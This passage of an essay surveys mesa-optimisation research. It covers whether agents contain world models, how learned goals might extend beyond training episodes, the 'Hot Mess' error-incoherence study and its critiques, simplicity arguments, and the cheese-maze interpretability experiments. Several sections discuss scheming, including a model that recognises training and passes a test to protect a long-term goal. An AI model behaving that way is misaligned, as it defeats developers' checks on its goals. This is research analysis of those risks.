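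The goals in their proof are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues showed that someone who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

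$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose a gate opens on half of all attempts and an agent has a failure rate of 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, its choices reveal the gate's probability to within 7.5 percentage points. At depth 10,001, they reveal it to within 0.75 points. Even with a failure rate of 90%, an agent's choices reveal the probability to within about 7 points if it can handle goals of depth 1,001.

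The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. For example, one could ask a robot to make the gate open either at most 60 times in 100 attempts or more than 60 times, and to show its choice by its first move. If the robot switches options when the threshold is raised past 70, the gate probably opens about 70% of the time. An agent with no information about the gate couldn't choose well across all these goals.

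Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that we may not be able to usefully narrow down any of the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. Roughly, if an agent prefers the left gate to the right one, we can tell that the left is more likely to open, but not whether their chances are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

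They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the proof's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to worlds they can't fully observe.

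The proofs distinguish agents by how many subgoals they can coordinate, not by how long those subgoals take. Reaching one distant town is therefore a goal of depth one, however long the drive. The main theorem gives no useful bound at that depth, and the result about immediate outcomes doesn't cover a long drive.

Richens and colleagues also say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. If Gleave's lookup table listed good actions for every situation and every one of these goals, a researcher could recover the probabilities from it, although the table would contain no map and would never compare two options. The theorem implies that a capable agent has the information a planner needs. To conclude that the agent searches, we'd have to add that storing all the answers is impractical, which is the argument about variety again.

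If an agent plans with a world model, improving that model may not make the agent safer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, a more accurate model can help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Why a searcher's goals might grow

A rule such as "go left at the church" specifies where it applies, so it does nothing in a town without a church. A search instead applies its criterion to whatever its world model predicts. When the model improves from predicting ten minutes ahead to predicting ten years ahead, the criterion may start to cover ten years as well, unless something prevents this, such as a deadline in the criterion.

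Ngo's report gave a related account, in which an agent's goals are made up of its concepts and so generalise when the concepts do. An agent that moves from a simulation to the real world might transfer its attitudes from simulated objects to their much more numerous real counterparts. If training always rewarded it for gathering resources, it might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Agents that had competed in a small arena might keep trying to beat each other when they could act on a much larger scale.

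But Ngo has also replied that ordinary goals keep their context. Someone who wants to win at chess usually wants to win the current game by playing it, not to find weaker opponents. "Deliver the parcel" could likewise generalise as "deliver the parcel I've been given, today, by road". Knowing that goals follow concepts isn't enough to predict which parts of the context a concept will include.

Carlsmith asks why a model's goal might extend beyond the "episode", his term for the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. One reason he gives is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, which doesn't expire after five minutes.

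The main reason to expect otherwise is that training penalises such goals whenever they reduce the score. Carlsmith imagines the maths model using its five minutes to write a letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century. That might be the best way to get it solved eventually, but it earns no reward. Developers can also look for these cases. For example, they can offer a model trained to collect gold coins the chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and penalise it if it accepts.

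How well this works depends on how often such choices arise. Suppose a model that accepts the trade loses all its reward for that episode. If the trade is offered in one episode in a thousand, wanting coins for all time reduces the model's average reward by only 0.1%. If developers offer it in one episode in ten, the loss is 10%, and training selects much more strongly against the goal. Carlsmith warns that the test may stop working once a model understands that it is in training, because the model could turn down the trade to protect its chances of collecting coins later.

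Carlsmith also doubts that models will measure time as we do. A model might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, or within a certain number of simulated steps, and it is unclear how many real hours or days that is. He thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, since a goal confined to the episode has to fit a particular stretch of calendar time.

A model might also extend its goals by reflecting on them. It could begin with a muddle of impulses towards gold coins and later settle on maximising their number over all time. Some humans have reached very long-term goals in roughly this way, but Carlsmith is sceptical about relying on the example, because many people never reflect so systematically and those who do often still choose to focus on the near future.

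Finally, how easily a goal can grow depends on whether it is separate from the rest of the model. In Wentworth's picture of a planner with a goal slot, removing a time limit might be a small change. Carlsmith thinks no tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future. If models are more like the undivided systems that Shah expects, gradient descent would have to change much more of the model to enlarge its goal. Search therefore makes larger goals more likely mainly when the searcher has a cleanly separate goal, and there is little direct evidence about how often searchers have one.

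### Training for long-term goals

Developers may also give AIs larger goals on purpose. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train, for example, an AI that makes a company as profitable as possible over the next year. He adds that wanting such an AI is different from wanting one that optimises the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion.

Developers already try to give models concerns that extend far beyond a training conversation. For example, they want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody would set it off for ten years. Training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily give it a long-term goal, because a rule against helping with bombs would produce the same refusal without the model predicting anything about the next decade. Rules are less useful for running a company for a year, because the right action keeps changing.

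Carlsmith thinks training for long-term goals makes models more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether developers use long episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term thinking. He thinks much useful work doesn't require such training. Models could find bugs, run short experiments and draft research papers under supervision, while people considered the long-term effects. But he suspects developers may train long-term optimisers anyway.

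If novel tasks favour search, training a model to run a company for a year could encourage both search and large goals, because the work involves a lot of novelty as well as a distant objective. Finding search and large goals in the same models therefore wouldn't show that either had caused the other.

### Whether errors become less consistent as tasks lengthen

A model could work on long tasks without one stable objective guiding it throughout. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail tend to make the same mistake each time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

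$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a fraction of the total error. Suppose a delivery robot stops 4 metres past the right door on average, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. Its total error is 4² + 3² = 25, and its error-incoherence is 9/25, or 36%.

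Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, all from the first half of 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

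Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model. So extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause incoherence by itself, and attempts that happen to run long may differ in some other way.

The experiment closest to mesa-optimisation used small transformers that the researchers trained to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

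$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b),$$

where b is the lowest point and A determines the shape of the bowl. The transformers learned to predict the optimiser's next step, written out in digits, from its current position. The researchers then let them run on their own predictions. Error-incoherence rose with every step, and larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over a long sequence.

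This shows how hard it can be to keep an optimisation process on course, since each small error changes the starting point for the next step. It is weaker evidence about whether training produces mesa-optimisers. The transformers learned to copy individual steps and got no reward for reaching the bottom, so training did not push them to correct their course. The optimiser they copied also follows a slope instead of comparing plans.

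RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), that a small transformer which misses the lowest point lacks ability and isn't pursuing some other goal. RobertM also objects that the measure can rate a system as less coherent after it has improved in every respect. If the delivery robot improved until it stopped 1 metre past the door on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, its error would fall from 25 to 5 while its error-incoherence rose from 36% to 80%. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

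A co-author of the study replied in the comments that it is hard to say what most of the experiments show about size, but the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors is "extremely robust". The researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that they had overstated some implications, especially in their blog post. They also argued that a model which schemed towards a fixed goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

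*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the longer attempts. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one could justify any of them. The post argues that the results would then reflect the questions and not the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that models lose track of information from early in a long task, and proposes repeating that information just before the model acts. If this fixed most of the errors, they would be failures of memory, and the model's goal might have been stable throughout. The post doesn't report testing this.

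The study also didn't directly test the strongest claim about mesa-optimisers, that one stable objective guides a model over time. Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at the same task. A robot that picked a wrong destination at random each morning and spent the day getting there by the best route would score as highly incoherent, although it pursued a single goal all day. One author acknowledged that the team hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other, which researchers would need to measure to find out whether a model's goal stays the same throughout a long task.

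## Whether simple goals are represented explicitly or approximated by heuristics

A system can pursue a goal consistently without representing it explicitly. For example, a basic thermostat can keep a greenhouse near 20°C with a metal strip that bends as it warms and switches off the heating at that temperature. Adding a description of the goal and a way to search for plans would make the thermostat much more complicated without making the greenhouse any warmer.

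A simple goal can make training more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser, because the goal takes few bits to store and a search guided by it can be compact. But if the goal also requires only simple behaviour, a mesa-optimiser can be less likely, because a few rules can produce that behaviour without representing the goal.

### Four combinations of goal and behaviour

| Goal | Behaviour | Example | Probable shortest program |
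|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | Keeping a greenhouse at 20°C | A rule |
| Simple | Complex | Getting checkmate | A search with a stored goal |
| Complex | Simple | Leaving parcels where a fussy customer wants them, if her porch always suits her | A rule |
| Complex | Complex | Furnishing houses to a family's taste | Either, depending on the details |

An explicit goal saves the most space when it is much shorter than the heuristics that would replace it. Checkmate is about as easy to define as three in a row, but no short list of heuristics is enough to play chess well, whereas one is enough for noughts and crosses.

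The fussy customer may want her parcels dry, hidden from the street, out of the dog's reach and clear of the door. Specifying these preferences could take thousands of bits, but if the porch always satisfies them, the delivery robot can just leave everything there. A robot that stored her preferences and searched for a suitable spot would choose the porch too. The two robots would behave differently only if something changed, such as the porch roof starting to leak, so training wouldn't favour the longer program unless such cases came up during training.

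A robot furnishing a house would need either a long description of the family's taste or a long list of rules about what goes where. If it had to furnish several houses with different layouts, the list would grow but the description would not.

A system can store a goal without using search. A thermostat with a dial keeps its target in an identifiable place, and turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains, but the thermostat doesn't compare options. A network could likewise represent a simple goal explicitly and pursue it with heuristics, so a researcher who finds the goal hasn't necessarily found a mesa-optimiser.

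### How many goals share the same search

Suppose a network needs 5,000 bits for search machinery that can work towards several goals, plus 50 bits to store each goal. It could instead achieve each goal with a separate set of heuristics, each set taking 4,000 bits. The last column of the table assumes that each goal takes 2,000 bits to store instead of 50.

| Number of goals | Heuristics | Search with 50-bit goals | Search with 2,000-bit goals |
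|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 5,050 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 5,100 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 5,150 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 5,500 | 25,000 |

For one goal, heuristics take fewer bits than search, however simple the goal is, because the search machinery alone takes 5,000 bits. For ten goals, search takes far fewer bits, even if the goals are complicated. If each goal is made forty times as long, search needs three goals instead of two before it takes fewer bits than heuristics.

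In general, if the machinery takes M bits, each goal takes g and each set of heuristics takes h, then search needs fewer bits for n goals when

$$n > \frac{M}{h-g},$$

provided that g is smaller than h. The simplicity of the goals has a large effect only when they are nearly as long as the rules that would achieve them. At 3,900 bits per goal, search is worthwhile only for more than 50 goals, and at 4,000 bits it never is.

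Vendrov once agreed with Wentworth that training would favour search with simple objectives, but only if the training covered a massive number of tasks. A network trained only to make people smile would gain nothing from the generality of search, so Vendrov expected it to learn a collection of responses to particular situations. He knew of no direct evidence that search with simple objectives is the more compact option inside a network. After further thought, he stopped agreeing with Wentworth and wrote his case against inner search.

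A planner like Wentworth's can be used for subgoals as well as final goals, for example to trap a queen or promote a pawn. So a network with one simple final goal could belong in the bottom row of the table.

The table assumes that the sets of heuristics have nothing in common. Suppose instead that 3,000 of the 4,000 bits are the same for every goal, such as rules about stopping at red lights. Heuristics for ten goals then take 3,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 13,000 bits. That is more than search takes with 50-bit goals but much less than it takes with 2,000-bit goals, so the simplicity of the goals matters a good deal more when heuristics overlap.

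The sum also leaves out running time, which is the basis of Vendrov's later argument, and the size of any world model the search needs. Gradient descent doesn't select networks by counting bits, either.

In the discussion where Vendrov made his claim about many tasks, another participant pointed out that a network can compress its goals as well as its plans. Instead of storing ten goals of 2,000 bits each, it might store one 3,000-bit procedure that works out a suitable goal from the situation. That would reduce the total for search from 25,000 bits to 8,000. Someone replied that such a procedure is just a more abstract goal, such as wanting to win, which means checkmate in chess and outscoring the other team in football.

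Such a procedure could work like Barnett's layer of fixed rules, setting targets without a single objective behind them. A preference for compact programs wouldn't rule this out.

### Why a learned objective might be simple

When a network performs search, its mesa-objective only has to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that many more objectives agree with the base objective on the training data than agree with it everywhere. With so many candidates, several are likely to be shorter than any objective that matches the base objective exactly.

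"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In use, it may find that the soil in a plant pot is a better source. The amount of dust in a container is presumably much easier to specify than everything people mean by a clean home.

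A mesa-objective can also improve the model's score by being quick to use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that stubbing it would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Real children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, so they don't need to work this out.

Suppose the delivery robot can do a million operations per decision. Predicting how satisfied a customer would be with a route takes 10,000 operations, so the robot can compare 100 routes. Estimating how soon a route reaches a yellow locker takes 100 operations, so it can compare 10,000 routes. The robot might score better by comparing more routes, even though lockers are an imperfect guide to satisfaction. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword" because it discourages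 search but, where search develops anyway, encourages objectives that differ from the intended one.

The shortest objective may take more computation to use than a longer one. "Maximise the number of parcels ever delivered" is very short, but a delivery robot would have to work out how each turn affects that number. A list of proxies takes more bits to specify but less computation per decision. Wentworth's rough guess is that human values come from tens of simple proxies, and that machine learning would probably produce even fewer.

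Training may also reach proxies more easily. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current values of the others, so a new part of the network helps only once the parts it depends on are in place. To pursue yellow lockers, the robot needs to predict how its actions affect how soon it reaches one. To pursue satisfied customers by way of lockers, it also needs to know how lockers relate to satisfaction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that mesa-optimisers might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to share the base objective.

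None of this shows that the bias towards simple objectives is strong. Deleting the word "today" from a goal might save 10 bits, which is 0.2% of the 5,050 bits in the table's smallest search program, and real networks are much larger. A slight difference in performance could easily outweigh that saving.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, part of his report on scheming, Carlsmith suggests that a strong bias towards simplicity could gradually turn a model that wants reward in the current episode into one with a simpler, longer-term goal. A strong bias towards speed could do the reverse, because a model with a long-term goal has to keep working out whether good behaviour still serves it.

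Carlsmith also doubts that gradient descent can always make such a change. In English, deleting three words turns "gold coins in this episode" into "gold coins", but it isn't clear that a small step towards the new goal would increase the reward.

### Simple in which format?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, compared wanting to be the most important person with wanting to be the most important person in the tribe. The first goal is shorter because it has no restriction. A bias towards simple goals could therefore produce large-scale ones. A searcher's goals can also grow in scale as its world model improves.

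Matthew Graves argued that which goals are simple depends on whether an agent stores them as a utility function or as a hierarchy of controllers. A utility function scores each possible state of the world, so restricting a goal of high status to status "in the tribe" adds a condition. A controller compares something it can sense with a target. People can sense how much those around them defer to them, so a controller for status in the tribe needs only that signal and a target level. Status among everyone alive would have to be measured another way, so the restricted goal may well be simpler for a controller.

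How simple a goal is also depends on the concepts an agent already has. In *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales. Maximising power could then be about as simple as maximising a certain molecular shape, and maximising human flourishing might not be much more complicated. He is therefore sceptical when people expect an extremely capable AI to end up with a goal as basic as making that shape because they think nothing could be simpler.

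### When values merge into simpler ones

Ngo mainly discusses how an agent's values might become simpler over time through *value systematisation*, in which the agent learns to represent its existing values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for maximising welfare. Similarly, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might come to value power over the world. The result isn't always bad, since an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting.

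Ngo describes this as "grokking values". *Grokking* is when a network that has stopped improving on its training data suddenly gets much better at new examples after further training. The usual explanation is that the network has replaced a complicated solution with a simpler one that generalises better.

Ngo calls the tendency to preserve existing values *conservatism*, and it works against systematising them. Gradient descent is one source of conservatism, because it changes a network slowly. People vary in how much they systematise, and hardly anyone feels the need to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do and so have a greater need for simple solutions.

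He also doubts that simpler values would make the whole agent simpler. Suppose an agent has ten values of 200 bits each, 2,000 bits in total, and could replace them with one value of 150 bits. It would then need to know what the new value implies in each of the ten areas the old values covered. If this takes 100 bits per area, the total falls to 1,150 bits. If it takes 250 bits per area, the total rises to 2,650, and systematising has made the agent more complicated.

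An agent can also simplify its values by narrowing them, which Ngo calls *value concretisation*. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if it is simpler, the broader value might disappear. Simplification can also broaden a goal by removing a restriction, so we can't predict from a bias towards simplicity alone whether goals will broaden or narrow.

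An agent with one simple value wouldn't need to refer to it all the time. Ngo notes that utilitarians don't calculate the effects on total welfare every time they act. They work out once that certain things are usually worth doing, then do them by default. An AI might similarly represent a simple goal explicitly and still do most things by heuristic. The goal would affect its behaviour mainly when the heuristics conflicted or failed. Researchers who studied only routine tasks could easily miss the goal.

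### The dispute over goal slots

Many of these arguments assume that a model keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly argue against the claim that advanced AIs are likely to scheme because so many different goals would give them a reason to. They think this claim is most plausible if a model has a slot that training could fill with almost any goal, so they also argue against the idea that models have such a slot.

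Belrose and Pope point out that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. They also quote Millidge, who argued that full flexibility is inefficient because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and can't take advantage of patterns specific to one task.

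In the calculation about bits, this holds for one goal but not for ten. Millidge was also describing a slot that accepts every possible goal, but a network might have a slot that accepts a much more limited range, as the Sokoban network seems to.

Belrose and Pope doubt that we could learn much about a model's behaviour from its inner objective, even if it has an explicit one. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is 1,024, this choice supplies at most ten bits of optimisation, and the rest comes from the language model, which proposes sensible plans. If N is very large, Belrose and Pope expect the planner to find plans that fool the classifier, not to blackmail the hospital's managers. One such plan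 would tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

This is a good reason not to infer a coherent, far-reaching goal from an explicit objective. But the planner generates options, scores them and selects one, which makes it an optimiser by the 2019 definition. Its objective also matters in practice, because some patients never have their operations as a result.

Belrose and Pope also favour *goal reductionism*, the view that talking about goals is just a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. They contrast this with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the small black dots are flies, natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which it was, but Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact, and that evolution only had to produce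 frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They accept that it is an open question which patterns of behaviour an AI will follow in unfamiliar situations, and the delivery robot's owners would need to answer that question before taking it to a city with yellow grit bins.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals help explain what people do. When he buys a flight to New York, he has a representation of wanting to go there and of how the flight will get him there. If AIs reason about explicit goals as strategically as people can, he thinks they have goals in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a weak sense. One of the essay's two authors answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Belrose said the section on goals was a fallback for readers who weren't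 persuaded by the essay's main objection to counting arguments. Wentworth thought the section's overall point was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans.

Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to using simplicity to predict goals. An efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, so if "simple" means short in such a language, calling a goal simple is just another way of calling it likely. Avoiding this circularity would require measuring which solutions training favours.

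A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game. A coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. A huge number of stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes, but they would presumably have been more complicated than collecting the coin.

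### A network that looks for cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. They trained one network, with 3.5 million parameters, on mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined its internals to find out how it represented these goals.

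Mini and colleagues began with about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in each maze, such as the distance from the corner to the cheese, let them predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after they took the number of steps into account. There is no obvious reason why straight-line distance would affect a planner that compared route lengths, so this looks more like a heuristic triggered by nearby cheese.

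About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 values. In 11 of these grids, high values mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with the corresponding ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These 11 grids therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but other information in them also has some effect.

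The researchers then raised a single value in one of these grids, out of the 32,768 values in all 128. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Across all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per step that the network would head straight for the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move is only about 1% and 3% respectively. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

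Mini and colleagues could also adjust the network's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They calculated the difference in its activity with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting that difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the network away. They could also weaken the attraction to the cheese and strengthen the attraction to the corner at the same time, without the changes interfering with each other. One would not expect this of a planner that represents a single goal in one place. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that its representations of them are redundant and spread out.

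The experiment shows that a network can represent something about a simple goal explicitly enough for researchers to redirect it, at least partly. The researchers didn't test whether the network searches, and it isn't clear that they changed its goal. Subtracting the difference that cheese made often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. The edits may therefore have changed where the network registered cheese, while leaving it just as attracted to cheese. That would be like making the delivery robot register an address on a different street, instead of giving it a different address.

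*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a more general version of this problem. Researchers who look for goals inside a model assume that a goal corresponds to a distinct internal state, but they still have to decide what that state means. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too pessimistic, since a researcher can at least test whether editing a network changes what it seeks or only where it looks.

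The same difficulty arises in recent work on language models. Arghal and colleagues decoded the goal position from a language model, but the model would need that information whether it planned a route or followed rules. They also found that the model encodes its map of the grid non-linearly, so moving the goal on that map may be harder than raising one value in a grid, as Mini and colleagues did.

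Only the cheese earned a reward in the cheese mazes, so they are close to the one-goal case, where the calculation in bits favours heuristics. Researchers could test that calculation by training some networks to reach one kind of object and others to reach whichever of ten kinds the researchers specify, all in the same mazes. If sharing machinery across targets matters as much as the calculation implies, the networks with ten targets should be much easier to redirect.
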